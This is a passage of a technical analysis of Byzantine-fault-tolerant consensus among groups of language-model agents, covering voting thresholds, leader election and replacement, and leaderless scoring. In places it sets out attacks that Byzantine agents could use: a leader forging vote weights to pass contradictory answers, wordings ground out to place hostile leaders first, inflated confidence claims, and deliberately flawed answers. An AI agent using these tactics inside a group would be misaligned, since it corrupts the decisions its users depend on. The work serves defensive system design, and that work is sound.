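*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/25</sup> ≈ 0.113.

After 25 runs without a failure, the experimenter can rule out failure rates above about 11% with 95% confidence. A system that leaves one question in ten undecided would still complete 25 runs without a failure 7% of the time. Likewise, if all 25 runs time out, the true success rate may still be as high as 11%.

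Lowering the upper limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. A single failure in those runs raises the limit.

Smaller samples are hardly usable for comparing conditions. Anand and Pappas ran ten games for each entry in most of their tables. With two Byzantine agents, no filter and the same randomness setting for the model, the success rate ranged from 10% to 70% across tables. The number of rounds explains little of this, since games of 10, 20 and 30 rounds succeeded 40%, 70% and 20% of the time. Seven successes in ten games are compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 89%. The effect of their filter was still large enough to detect, but an effect of ten or twenty percentage points would not have been.

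The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. Repeating one question 299 times shows very little about how the group handles other questions, so the runs should cover many questions. Models from one provider may all slow down during a busy hour, which can make a batch of runs fail together. Alternating attacked and unattacked runs prevents such an hour from affecting only one side of the comparison.

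In the example, 299 runs with three silent leaders take about 35 hours when run sequentially, and each further behaviour or order adds more runs. It is faster to record the models' answers and response times once and replay them in thousands of simulated runs. Replay is enough to test timeouts, elections and vote counting against silent or slow leaders. It cannot show how followers judge a plausible but flawed proposal they have never seen, so those runs need live models.

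## Checking what the voting rule rejects and accepts

The delay calculations assumed that every honest leader succeeds. In Trusted MultiLLMN, many would fail because a follower approves the leader's answer only if its own is no better. This quality vote can reject sound answers and accept mediocre ones, although Luo and colleagues intend it to find the best response available.

### How honest leaders lose the vote

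Suppose ten agents have equal weight, vote honestly and all rank the ten answers in the same order. A proposal needs more than two thirds of the weight, which means seven votes, including the leader's own. The agent with the best answer gets all ten votes. The agent with the second-best answer gets nine, because the agent with the best answer refuses. The fourth-best gets seven and the fifth-best gets six. Six of the ten honest agents therefore cannot succeed as leader on this question, even if all ten answers are correct and some are just clearer than others.

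The earlier formula for a random order without repeats applies here if *f* counts all the agents that cannot succeed. If *k* of *n* agents can succeed, the average number of attempts, including the successful one, is therefore

(*n* + 1)/(*k* + 1).

With ten agents, four of whom can succeed, the average is 11/5 = 2.2 attempts.

Now suppose three of the ten agents are hostile, always vote no and fail whenever they lead. An honest leader needs the votes of all seven honest agents, and only the best honest answer gets them. The average rises to 11/2 = 5.5 attempts. If a hostile leader takes up 120 seconds and every other attempt takes 60, the average delay is 420 seconds, equal to the worst-case delay when every honest leader succeeded.

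Real agents will not all rank the answers alike, and disagreement can make matters worse. Suppose the ten answers are equally good, but each follower fails to notice this and prefers its own answer to the leader's half the time. Without hostile agents, a leader then wins the vote 25% of the time. With three hostile agents, all six honest followers must approve, which happens 1.6% of the time. Even if every honest agent took a turn as leader, none would win the vote on about nine questions in ten.

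A follower approves if it recognises that the leader's answer is as good as its own, so the rule works better for short answers that can match exactly, such as "covered". For longer answers, the designer could tell followers to approve unless the leader's answer contains an error that their own does not.

### What weighting repairs

Luo and colleagues counter hostile voters by reducing their voting weight. Suppose the three hostile agents have a weight of 0.02 each and the seven honest agents share the remaining 0.94 equally. Five honest votes then total 0.671, just over two thirds, so any of the three best honest agents can succeed. The average number of attempts falls from 5.5 to 11/4 = 2.75.

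The margin is thin. If each hostile agent had a weight of 0.025, five honest votes would total only 0.661, just under two thirds, so only two leaders could succeed and the average would be 3.67. Reducing the hostile agents' weight to zero would not let a fourth honest agent succeed, because four of seven equal votes are less than two thirds.

Weighting by quality also gives more votes to the agents that have the most reason to reject others' answers, because their own answers are the best. In their preprint, Luo and colleagues had 15 volunteers score ten models and turned the scores into quality weights. Qwen 2.5 received 0.206, GPT-4o 0.175 and Kimi 0.147, while the weakest model received 0.027.

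Suppose all ten models vote with these weights, and their answers rank in the same order as the weights. Qwen and GPT-4o succeed as leaders, GPT-4o with 0.794 of the weight behind its answer, but Kimi fails with 0.619. Two leaders can succeed instead of four, so the average number of attempts rises from 2.2 to 3.67 even without any hostile agent. If quality determines only half of each weight and the agents share the other half equally, three leaders can succeed and the average is 2.75.

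This may help explain a result in the preprint. When Luo and colleagues put more emphasis on quality, users were more satisfied but consensus became less efficient. The journal version reports the gain in satisfaction but drops the remark about efficiency.

Unequal weights can also reduce the number of agents an attacker needs. A group of ten equally weighted agents can tolerate three Byzantine members. With the quality weights above, Qwen and GPT-4o have a combined weight of 0.381, so an attacker who controls just those two can block every proposal from the others.

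### When the leader sets the weights

In Trusted MultiLLMN, the weight that leader *i* gives agent *j* is

*W*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *αA*<sub>*ij*</sub> + *βB*<sub>*ij*</sub>, with *α* + *β* = 1.

Here *A* is the agent's share of all quality scores and *B* is its share of all trust scores, both as the leader sees them. The leader may recalculate the weights at the start of each attempt, which Luo and colleagues call its "prerogative".

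A malicious leader could give itself a weight of 0.7 and pass any proposal with its own vote. Limiting the leader's own weight would not be enough to prevent abuse. Suppose D leads the group of four and takes only 0.25 for itself. It proposes "covered", gives A 0.45, and gives B and C 0.15 each. If A approves, the proposal has 0.70 of the weight and passes. D then proposes "not covered" with 0.45 for B and 0.15 each for A and C, and this passes if B approves. The group has then accepted contradictory answers although no honest agent voted for both. The usual argument about overlapping quorums does not rule this out because it holds only when both votes use the same weights.

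Luo and colleagues do not list false weights as a threat or describe a defence against them. Neither of their algorithms requires the leader to publish the weights or the followers to check them. They leave the calculation of trust scores to other research and assume distributions of trust in their simulations. Their safety proof requires (2*f* + 1)/*n* of the weight for a decision and assumes that Byzantine agents hold at most *f*/*n*, but a leader that sets the weights can easily raise their share above that limit.

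The threshold signature might offer some protection. A conventional one requires a fixed number of signers, so if that number were seven of ten, no leader could pass a proposal alone. But every proposal would then need seven approvals regardless of its supporters' weights, so the weighting could no longer help an honest leader overcome more than three hostile voters. Luo and colleagues do not explain how their signature accounts for weights.

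Lee and colleagues measured the harm false weights can do by testing CP-WBFT, a protocol that selects answers by the confidence each agent reports in its own answer. One hostile agent among seven always claimed full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the agents' accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. On 100 mathematics problems, it fell from 52.7% to 42.3%. In Lee and colleagues' own protocol, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the senders' claims about them. With this protocol, accuracy stayed at 69.5% on the common-sense questions and rose from 53.7% to 54.1% on the mathematics problems.

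A leader-driven vote cannot copy this directly, because all agents must count with the same weights. Instead, each agent could publish signed scores for the others, and ordinary code could take the median score for each agent. As long as Byzantine agents are a minority of the scorers, they cannot push the median outside the range of the honest scores. The code should fix the weights before anyone knows who will lead, and cap them so that no *f* agents together hold a third of the total weight. Followers should sign the weights along with their votes, so that if a leader substitutes its own weights, it cannot produce a valid proof.

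### How a mediocre answer wins

The group stops at the first proposal that passes, even if a later leader would have offered something better. Jo and Park illustrate this with seven agents, numbered from the best answer to the worst, and a majority quorum of four. Agent 4 leads and votes for its own proposal. Agents 5, 6 and 7, which have worse answers, also approve, so the proposal passes and the group never votes on the better answers of agents 1, 2 and 3.

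If all agents rank the answers alike and vote honestly, the worst answer that can pass a quorum of *q* among *n* agents has rank *n* − *q* + 1. A two-thirds quorum among the seven agents needs five votes, so the third-best answer is the worst that can pass. In the group of ten with a quorum of seven, any of the four best answers can pass. If the leader order is random, each of the four agents that proposed them is equally likely to lead before the other three, so the group returns the best answer only one time in four.

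A Byzantine leader can exploit the same weakness, within limits. With two accomplices among the ten agents, it still needs approval from four of the seven honest agents, so its answer must seem at least as good as theirs. Obvious nonsense fails, but a competent answer with a small, deliberate flaw may pass, especially if the four weakest honest agents are poor judges.

Luo and colleagues report that volunteers were 20.5% more satisfied with Trusted MultiLLMN than with a single model chosen at random. Always asking the best-rated model would be a fairer baseline. In the preprint's ratings, that model, Qwen 2.5, scored 88.7 points, about 9% above the ten-model average of 81.5. The satisfaction result also does not show how often the vote selected the best answer available.

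### Jo and Park's test on exam questions

Jo and Park tried to measure how much accuracy a quorum vote loses. Their worker agents, small open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, answered 100 random questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. More capable models scored the answers. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score gave 71 correct results, compared with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a majority.

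Jo and Park held no votes for the two baselines. They assumed that the leader always had the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass. For *N* workers, they put its rank at (*N* + 1)/3 for the two-thirds quorum and (*N* + 1)/2 for the majority, both rounded up. With nine workers, the largest number they mention in their set-up, these are the fourth- and fifth-ranked answers. The fourth gets six of nine votes, which is exactly two thirds. Trusted MultiLLMN requires more than two thirds, so it would have rejected this answer.

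This assumption makes the baselines look worse, because a randomly chosen leader would often have a better answer. Suppose there were nine workers, and the second- and third-ranked answers were each correct on between 64 and 71 questions. If the four best answers were equally likely to win, the two-thirds quorum would average about 66 to 69 correct results, and Jo and Park's advantage would shrink from seven points to between two and five. By the same calculation, the majority quorum would average about 63 to 65 correct results instead of 50.

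Jo and Park also assume that every follower votes according to one common ranking, which probably favours the baselines. In Trusted MultiLLMN, each small model would have to judge its own answer against the leader's and would sometimes choose wrongly. The test also does not show whether one of the stronger models would have done better by answering the questions itself.

With only 100 questions, the seven-point gap could be due to chance. If the two methods had answered separate samples of 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −6 to 20 points. Comparing them question by question would be more precise, but Jo and Park don't report how many questions the methods differed on. If their system alone was right on ten questions and the two-thirds quorum alone was right on three, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 9% of the time. The 21-point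 lead over the majority quorum is too large to be due to chance, but much of it comes from the leader's assumed rank.

### What a higher threshold costs

A higher threshold filters out more weak answers but also makes more attempts fail. The table shows this for ten equally weighted agents that rank answers the same way and lead in random order. In the last column, three of the ten agents are hostile, meaning they vote no and fail as leaders.

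| Votes needed | Leaders who can succeed | Average rank of the accepted answer | Average attempts | Average attempts with three hostile agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 1.83 | 3.67 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 | no decision |
| 9 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.67 | no decision |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | no decision |

Without hostile agents, the average rank multiplied by the average number of attempts is always 5.5, so halving the rank doubles the attempts.

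The designer often has little freedom to choose the quorum. It must be larger than (*n* + *f*)/2 for safety and no larger than *n* − *f* for liveness. With ten agents, three of them Byzantine, only a quorum of seven satisfies both conditions. If the design must tolerate only one Byzantine agent, any quorum from six to nine satisfies them.

Experiments with real models show a smaller gain in quality than the table suggests. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), three agents running Llama 3 8B discussed questions until enough of them agreed. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, 80.0% of discussions ended in the first round when a majority was enough, and 59.5% when all three had to agree. Requiring unanimity raised the average from 1.28 to 1.68 rounds. Accuracy was 53.2% with a majority and 54.2% with unanimity, a difference well within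 the variation between runs. Kaesberg also tested a threshold of 66%, but with three agents this also requires two votes, which is probably why the results were so close to those for a majority.

Unanimity did no better across a wider range of tasks. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared the thresholds on six benchmarks, and unanimity scored within 2.3 points of a majority on each. Stricter thresholds did help with reading questions whose answers were not in the given text. According to Kaesberg's thesis, such questions are often written to mislead the reader, so a wrong answer can look convincing.

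The gain was probably small partly because the agents approved too readily. When Kaesberg and colleagues let each agent approve as many answers as it liked, 59% of discussions ended without a decision because agents often approved every answer, which led to ties. In a leader-driven vote, the same habit would let weak proposals pass. The study used small models from 2024, with the same model for every agent in a discussion, so stronger or more varied models may be stricter.

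A designer can test the voting rule by giving followers a mix of sound and deliberately flawed proposals. Suppose each follower approves 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the flawed ones, independently of the others. With ten agents and a quorum of seven, 99% of sound proposals and 48% of flawed ones pass. Raising the quorum to nine cuts these figures to 77% and 7%. But if the followers share blind spots and always vote alike, 60% of flawed proposals pass whatever the quorum.

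Such shared errors are less likely when agents use different models and when followers write their own answers before seeing the leader's. Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy rose by up to 3.3% when all agents drafted answers independently before the discussion. Trusted MultiLLMN sends followers the question and the leader's answer together. Its software should instead send the question first and withhold the leader's answer until the follower has written its own.

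## Choosing and replacing leaders

Some leaders will fail even with a good voting rule, and the group has to replace them. Its designer must decide who leads first, when the followers give up on a leader, who leads next, and what the next leader takes over. Different attackers exploit mistakes in each of these choices.

### Who leads first

If the user picks the first leader, as in Trusted MultiLLMN, an attacker can lead often by running a popular agent. If agents race to lead, as in BlockAgents, an attacker can win by skipping the work. Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, prevents both attacks by numbering the attempts and fixing in advance which agent leads each one.

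In PBFT, a leader stays in place until the followers suspect it. This saves work, but it also lets a bad leader ignore one user's questions for a long time. Cohen, Gelashvili and colleagues (2021), in *Be Aware of Your Leaders*, give this censorship as one reason to change leaders regularly, even when nothing has gone wrong.

Some designers may prefer to derive the order of leaders from the question, for instance from its hash. This is risky if the attacker can submit questions. With ten agents, three of them Byzantine, one order in 120 puts all three first. The attacker can test different wordings on their own computer and will find one that produces such an order after about 120 attempts on average. Adding a random value that nobody knows until the question has been submitted prevents this search.

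### When followers give up

Followers cannot give up on a leader if they don't know it has a question to answer. In Trusted MultiLLMN, the user sends the question to only one agent, so if that agent stays silent, no other agent starts a timer. PBFT solves this by having a client that gets no reply in time send its request to all the replicas, which pass it to the leader and start their timers.

Byzantine followers may also try to remove an honest leader by complaining about it. In PBFT, complaints from *f* agents are too few to cause a replacement. A follower whose own timer is still running joins only after *f* + 1 others have complained, because at least one of them must be honest. In the running example of ten agents, three of them Byzantine, that takes four complaints. The timer for the next leader starts once 2*f* + 1 agents, here seven, have asked for the change, so that the agents'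 waiting periods overlap.

It is harder to choose a timeout for language models than for databases. In Ruan and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, the fastest of three commercial models took 1.3 seconds per round and the slowest took 15.2. On general-knowledge questions, they took 2.5 and 45 seconds. Setting a separate timeout for each model would help only partly, because the slowest model varied between rounds. On school mathematics, it was DeepSeek-R1 in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%.

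Suppose an honest leader needs 20 seconds in 50% of cases, 50 seconds in 30%, 110 seconds in 15% and 290 seconds in 5%. Three of the ten agents are Byzantine and stay silent when they lead, and the group draws each leader independently. The table compares four timeouts. The fourth column assumes that each new leader's speed varies by chance. The last column assumes a hard question that takes every honest leader 110 seconds.

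| Timeout | Honest leaders replaced too early | Delay from three silent leaders | Average time to decision, speed varies by leader | Average time to decision, hard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 50% | 90 s | 76 s | no decision |
| 60 s | 20% | 180 s | 78 s | no decision |
| 120 s | 5% | 360 s | 104 s | 161 s |
| 300 s | 0% | 900 s | 185 s | 239 s |

A timeout of 30 seconds removes half the honest leaders but still gives the shortest average decision time, because the next leader may well be quicker. This works only if the delay comes from the leader. If the question takes every leader more than 30 seconds, each honest leader times out in turn and the group never decides. A timeout of 300 seconds removes no honest leaders, but three silent leaders can then delay the group by 15 minutes.

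Doubling the timeout after each failure handles both cases fairly well. If the first timeout is 30 seconds, a group of honest agents with the hard question would time out after 30 seconds, time out again after another 60, and decide 110 seconds into the third attempt, for a total of 200 seconds. The first timeout can therefore be short, as long as the group returns to it for the next question.

A system can detect a crashed leader without waiting for the timeout. The software that runs Ruan and colleagues' protocol, Aegean, checks for crashed processes with heartbeats, which are short signals that a working process sends at regular intervals. A missing heartbeat can reveal a crashed leader within seconds, even if an honest model call may take minutes. The software also uses a separate time limit for models that stall, which is still necessary because a malicious leader can keep sending heartbeats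 while doing nothing else.

### Who leads next

A fixed order is the easiest rule to check, and it limits the damage from malicious agents to *f* failures in a row. But agents that have stopped working keep getting turns as leader until somebody removes them.

An attacker who knows the fixed order also knows whom to target next. If a public random draw just before each attempt chooses the leader instead, the attacker cannot know the target until then. Agents must not be able to influence the draw. *Jolteon and Ditto* (Gelashvili, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2021) uses a threshold signature on the attempt number. Each agent contributes a share, any *f* + 1 shares produce the same signature, and its hash determines the leader. The Byzantine agents cannot compute the result early, because they need a share from at least one honest agent, and they cannot change it, because only one valid signature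 exists.

#### Choice by past behaviour

Cohen and colleagues designed Carousel to keep crashed agents from leading. It uses the signatures that the group has already collected:

1. At the start of an attempt, each agent checks whether it has a committed decision from the attempt just before.
2. If it has, it lists the agents that signed that decision, since they were working a moment ago.
3. It removes the *f* agents whose proposals the group committed most recently, so that a few agents cannot pass the leadership among themselves.
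4. It picks the leader from the remaining names by a fixed rule that all agents share.
5. If it has no such decision, it falls back on the fixed order.

With ten agents, at least seven sign and at most three drop out, which leaves at least four candidates. Two agents may still disagree about who leads, because a Byzantine leader can send the latest decision to some agents and not others. Cohen and colleagues prove that the group makes progress anyway. In their tests with a version of HotStuff, Carousel doubled throughput when there were no faults, and raised it twentyfold and cut latency to a fifth when there were.

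The proven limit on the number of failed leaders covers only runs where agents crash. A Byzantine agent that votes reliably as a follower stays on the list and can stall whenever it leads. Against such agents, the guarantee is one committed proposal from an honest agent in every 5*f* + 2 attempts, or 17 in the example, whereas a fixed order reaches an honest leader within four attempts.

Other designs score a leader's conduct more directly. The scheme in *Reputation-Based Leader Election under Partial Synchrony* adds one point for each of a leader's proposals that the group finalizes and deducts *n* points, where *n* is the size of the group, when the leader's attempt times out. In a group of ten, one timeout cancels the credit for ten finalized proposals. This penalizes a leader that stalls, but also an honest one that times out because its question is hard.

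*HammerHead* (2023) scores agents by how often they vote for leaders, which discourages Byzantine agents from withholding their votes. This makes sense for database replicas, since an honest replica has no reason to refuse a valid proposal, but it would reward language-model agents that approve everything and penalize those that find errors. Carousel has a milder form of this problem, because an agent that rejected the last proposal for a good reason is missing from the list of signers. A group that judges quality should therefore give equal credit for signed yes and no votes that arrive in time.

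#### Secret choice

Anyone who can read the group's records can predict Carousel's next leader, and a public draw exposes the leader before it has proposed anything. A secret draw avoids this exposure. The best-known version is used in Algorand, a blockchain that Gilad, Hemo and colleagues described in 2017. Each agent feeds a public random value and its own private key into a verifiable random function. The function returns a number that looks random and a proof that the agent computed it correctly. If the number falls below a threshold, the agent may lead.

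Nobody else can tell which agent has won until the winner sends its proposal and proof together. The others check the proof with the winner's public key. An attacker now learns the leader's identity, but the proposal is already on its way. The survey *Deconstructing Blockchains* (2019) mentions plans for the blockchain protocol LibraBFT in which such functions could also select the members of the voting committee.

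Because each agent draws separately, the number of winners varies. If each of ten agents has a 10% chance of winning, there is a 39% chance that exactly one wins, a 35% chance that nobody wins and a 26% chance that several win. Raising each agent's chance to 30% reduces the chance of having no winner to about 3%, but several agents will then often propose at once. The followers keep the proposal with the best number.

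Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues showed in *Single Secret Leader Election* (2020) how to choose exactly one winner. In one of their constructions, every agent adds a disguised token to a list, and the agents take turns shuffling the list and disguising the tokens again. A public random number then picks a position in the list. Only the owner of the token there recognizes it, and the owner can prove ownership when ready to propose.

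A secretly chosen leader reveals its identity when it sends its first message. In HotStuff the leader must also collect the votes, so an attacker can flood it as soon as it has proposed. In PBFT the followers send their votes to one another and can finish without the leader. An attacker watching the network can also identify a language-model leader before its first message if only one agent is calling its model. To prevent this, all the agents should write an answer, not only the leader.

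Choosing the leader by secret draw does not help if the winner is already malicious. If three of ten agents are Byzantine, one of them wins a fair draw 30% of the time, whether the draw is secret or public. Secrecy even makes a malicious winner harder to deal with. If it stays silent, the other agents can't tell which agent failed, whereas they could record the failure of a publicly known leader.

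The table compares the four rules. The last column covers only the language-model systems discussed so far.

| Rule | Agents malicious from the start | Attacker who prepares in advance | Crashed agents | Use with language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | At most *f* failures in a row | No protection | Fail again in every cycle | Jo and Park simulated rotation |
| Public random draw | Few failures on average, but no limit on a run if agents can repeat | Protected until the draw | Fail whenever drawn | GenLayer's test network |
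| Past behaviour | Stopped only if their record shows misconduct | No protection | Soon stop leading | None; Luo and colleagues' trust scores affect votes, not who leads |
| Secret draw | As for a public draw, but silent leaders stay anonymous | Protected until the leader speaks | Fail whenever drawn | None |

For a small group of agents with known owners, choosing leaders in a fixed order and removing dead agents quickly is probably enough. The secret draw is worth its complexity when outsiders can flood or break into agents and most agents are honest.

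### What the next leader inherits in PBFT

A leader may fail after some followers have already accepted its proposal. If the next leader then got a different answer approved, honest agents would hold conflicting decisions. PBFT prevents this by making the new leader prove what happened before:

1. A follower whose timer expires stops taking part in the current attempt and sends a signed view-change message to all the others. For every proposal that it saw win the first vote, the message contains the proposal and 2*f* matching signed votes.
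2. The next leader waits for 2*f* valid messages from others and adds its own. It sends all of them out in a new-view message, together with the proposals it must repeat. Where the messages report different proposals for the same place in the record, it has to repeat the one from the latest attempt.
3. The followers do the same computation on the same messages. If the leader's list is correct, they vote on the repeated proposals under the new leader.

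Suppose A, B, C and D are deciding on the burst pipe again, and B has accepted "covered" just before leader A crashes. B could accept only after at least two honest agents had seen "covered" win the first vote. The new leader needs view-change messages from three of the four agents, and any three include at least one of those two. Even a malicious leader must therefore repeat "covered", because its followers would notice if it did not.

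With ten agents and one proposal in progress, the proof in the new-view message can contain 56 signatures, because it consists of seven view-change messages with up to eight signatures each. Castro and Liskov published the rules in 1999 but did not measure them, because the software they tested did not yet replace leaders.

### What the next leader inherits in HotStuff

Yin, Malkhi and colleagues (2018), in *HotStuff*, made the handover cheaper by adding one more vote to every attempt. All messages go through the leader, who combines each set of *n* − *f* votes into a single signature, called a certificate. The handover works as follows:

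1. A follower whose timer expires sends the next leader a new-view message with the latest first-vote certificate that it holds.
2. The next leader waits for *n* − *f* of these messages, picks the certificate from the latest attempt, and makes a proposal that builds on the one it certifies.
3. The group votes three times. Before sending its third vote, a follower locks onto the proposal. From then on, it accepts a conflicting proposal only if that proposal comes with a certificate from a later attempt than its lock.
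4. After the third vote, the leader announces the decision with the final certificate.

The lock prevents the agents from later deciding on a conflicting proposal. With ten agents, a decision requires seven agents to cast the third vote. At least four of those seven are honest, and they are then locked. A conflicting proposal would also need seven votes, but only the six other agents could vote for it.

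The second vote protects liveness. Before any honest agent can lock, at least *f* + 1 honest agents have received the first-vote certificate, so the next leader is sure to learn of it from one of them. Without the second vote, a single honest agent might lock onto a certificate that no other agent has seen. It would then reject the next leader's proposal, and if the Byzantine agents also withheld their votes, the proposal would fail. Yin and colleagues show that this can repeat forever, with a different locked agent each time. Protocols with only two votes need either PBFT's longer proof or a leader that waits for the maximum network delay.

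The number of signatures and authentication codes needed to replace a leader grows with the cube of the group's size in PBFT and in direct proportion to it in HotStuff. Gelashvili and colleagues object that HotStuff's count leaves out the messages followers use to agree to change leaders at the same time, which in practice grow with the square of the group's size. They therefore went back to two votes in Jolteon, a version of HotStuff in which the new leader attaches a proof after a failed attempt. This reduced latency by 200 to 300 milliseconds.

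How long it takes to replace a leader is less clear. Yin and colleagues tried to compare HotStuff with BFT-SMaRt, a library based on PBFT, but BFT-SMaRt got stuck when they forced frequent leader changes. They also note that the time depends heavily on the timeout and the election method, so they published counts of the extra signatures and authentication codes instead of times.

For ten agents that call language models, a few hundred extra signatures or milliseconds hardly matter. PBFT's voting pattern seems the better fit because followers see one another's votes, so a leader that disappears after proposing does no harm. For hundreds of agents, HotStuff's savings would matter more.

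Both protocols need one change for language models. When a new leader repeats a proposal that a certificate protects, followers must accept it based on the certificate, without asking their models to judge it again. A model that approved an answer once may reject it the second time, and the group might never complete a decision that some agents have already acted on. Ordinary program code should check the certificate and cast this vote.

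Trusted MultiLLMN follows HotStuff in sending every vote through the leader, but Luo and colleagues give no rule for passing certificates to the next leader. If a leader crashes after its answer has passed both votes and reached the user, no rule requires the next leader to give the same answer.

### Reusing the followers' answers

A new leader has to inherit only a certificate. It could also take over the agents' existing answers, which would make a retry take much less work. The savings below are an inference, since no source tests them after a leader fails. Aegean comes closest, because its new leaders collect stored solutions, but Ruan and colleagues did not stop a leader in their experiments.

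Suppose writing an answer takes 30 seconds and comparing two answers takes 10. In Trusted MultiLLMN, the leader writes an answer, then the followers write theirs, then they compare their answers with the leader's, so each attempt takes 70 seconds. If three leaders' proposals fail and the fourth succeeds, the four attempts take 280 seconds. If all ten agents instead write their answers at the start and keep them, the same four attempts take 30 + 4 × 10 = 70 seconds, and the number of model calls falls from 76 to 46.

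The gain is greater when leaders are silent, because the timeout no longer has to allow time for a model call and could fall from 120 seconds to perhaps 10. Three silent leaders would then delay the group by 30 seconds instead of 360.

This works only if every agent receives the question at the start. In Trusted MultiLLMN, if the leader stays silent, the followers have nothing to reuse. The agents should also send one another a hash of each answer as soon as they finish it, and followers should reject any later proposal that does not match its author's hash. Otherwise, a malicious agent could read the other answers and the reasons for earlier rejections, then tailor a false answer to them.

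PBFT can use several answers at once. For values that replicas cannot compute identically, such as the time on a clock, Castro and Liskov let the leader collect signed values from 2*f* + 1 replicas and propose them all together. Every replica then applies the same fixed rule, such as taking the median. Agents could combine short answers in this way by taking the most common one. Long answers have no median, so the group would still have to judge them.

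Old answers are sometimes not worth keeping. If several leaders in a row lose the vote because all the agents misread the question, another old answer will probably fail too. Similarly, when too few healthy agents remain, the software behind Aegean starts again unless the group already has a candidate answer, in which case it keeps that answer and continues with new agents.

### When leaders keep failing

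No rule for choosing leaders helps against an attacker who can silence each one before its proposal gets through. Gelashvili and colleagues built Ditto for this case. It runs like Jolteon while leaders succeed and switches to a leaderless procedure when an attempt times out. With ten agents, three of them Byzantine, the procedure works as follows:

1. Each agent whose timer expires sends the others a signed timeout message with its latest certificate. Once seven agents have done so, all enter the fallback.
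2. Every agent makes a proposal, and all the agents vote on all the proposals.
3. As soon as an agent sees that any first proposal has won its vote, it makes a second proposal that builds on it, and the agents vote again.
4. An agent that sees a winning second proposal signs its certificate and sends it to everyone.
5. When an agent has such certificates from seven agents, it releases its share of a random draw. Four shares reveal the result, and the group continues from the proposals of the agent drawn.

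The attacker learns which agent won the draw only after the work is complete, so silencing the winner then achieves nothing. At least seven of the ten agents have finished by that time, so the draw produces a new decision in at least two thirds of cases. One pass takes seven message delays, and a decision takes at most 10.5 on average, compared with five when a leader succeeds.

Gelashvili and colleagues tested Ditto on Amazon servers in five regions. When leaders had failed, Ditto handled 30–50% more transactions than HotStuff and Jolteon. When the network was unstable, HotStuff and Jolteon stopped completely. Under attack, Ditto performed almost the same as a protocol that never uses a leader, and in good conditions it had 50% higher throughput than that protocol.

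Ditto also avoids waiting for a timeout before every fallback. If no leader succeeds after the first fallback, the agents skip the timer for most of the following passes, in runs of 5, then 25 and so on. In a long attack, the first 31 passes include only three timeouts. With 120-second timeouts, the agents wait six minutes instead of 62.

All these results come from replicas that approve any valid transaction, and none of the language-model systems discussed so far has such a fallback. With one, a group of ten agents would have to judge ten answers instead of one, which takes up to 90 comparisons instead of nine. The second proposal could be left empty so that agents don't have to judge it. One approved answer should then be enough for everyone to finish, but it would often be the first answer to win its vote rather than the best. The fallback uses the same voting rule, so it also stalls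 if no answer can win a quorum.

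## Doing without a leader

A fallback like Ditto's stops relying on a leader only after leaders have failed. Some designs for language-model agents never appoint a leader, so the group never waits for a replacement and an attacker cannot stop the group by silencing one agent. The group still has to decide whose judgement of the answers counts and how to combine conflicting judgements.

### How DecentLLMs reaches a decision

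Jo and Park divide the agents in their system, DecentLLMs, into workers, which write answers, and evaluators, which judge them. A question passes through five steps:

1. The user sends the question to all the workers. Each worker calls its own model without seeing the other answers, then sends its answer to all the evaluators.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20. The criteria are whether the answer contradicts known facts, invents facts, departs from the instructions, departs from the context or reasons illogically. High scores mean few such faults, so a perfect answer gets 100 points in total.
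3. Each evaluator sends its scores to all the other evaluators.
4. Each evaluator combines the scores for each answer with a geometric median and picks the answer with the highest result. A hash breaks ties.
5. The evaluators send their choice to the user, who should receive the same answer from a majority of them.

Workers and evaluators send their answers and scores by reliable broadcast, a procedure in which the receivers compare the messages they got from the sender. Either all honest receivers accept the same message or none do, so a worker cannot send different answers to different evaluators. After step 3, all honest evaluators have the same scores and run the same calculation on them, so they don't need to vote.

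### What the geometric median does

The geometric median of several points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. If *n* evaluators give an answer the score lists *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>*n*</sub>, their geometric median is the list *z* that minimises

|*z* − *A*<sub>1</sub>| + |*z* − *A*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*z* − *A*<sub>*n*</sub>|.

Each term is a straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences on the five criteria. The mean minimises the sum of the squared distances, so a score far from the rest affects the mean much more than it affects the geometric median. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

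Suppose four evaluators, one of them Byzantine, score two answers on two criteria.

| | Sound answer | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest evaluators | (14, 10), (10, 14), (11, 11) | (8, 4), (4, 8), (7, 7) |
| Byzantine evaluator | (0, 0) | (20, 20) |
| Mean | (8.75, 8.75), total 17.5 | (9.75, 9.75), total 19.5 |
| Geometric median | (11, 11), total 22 | (7, 7), total 14 |

The mean ranks the advertisement first, while the geometric median ranks the sound answer first. The distances from (11, 11) to the sound answer's four scores add up to 21.9, compared with 26.3 from the mean.

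Jo and Park chose the geometric median because it tolerates more Byzantine evaluators than two other robust rules, Krum and Bulyan. By their formulas, a group of 15 evaluators could tolerate seven Byzantine members with the geometric median, six with Krum and three with Bulyan. They don't explain how they turn the five numbers in the median into a single score for ranking, but presumably they add the numbers up.

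### Six Byzantine evaluators, then seven

In a test on one exam question, Jo and Park used eight honest evaluators running on eight different models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They then added Byzantine evaluators one at a time. Each gave 100 points to the Byzantine worker's answer and 0 to every other answer. DecentLLMs still picked a correct answer with six Byzantine evaluators, but with seven it picked the Byzantine worker's answer.

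Eight of the fifteen evaluators were still honest at that point, so an honest majority was not enough. Jo and Park state the limit inconsistently. For 15 evaluators, one of their formulas allows seven Byzantine members and another only six.

Applied to their published scores, the mean would have ranked the best honest answer first with five Byzantine evaluators but not with six, so in this example the geometric median tolerated only one more than the mean.

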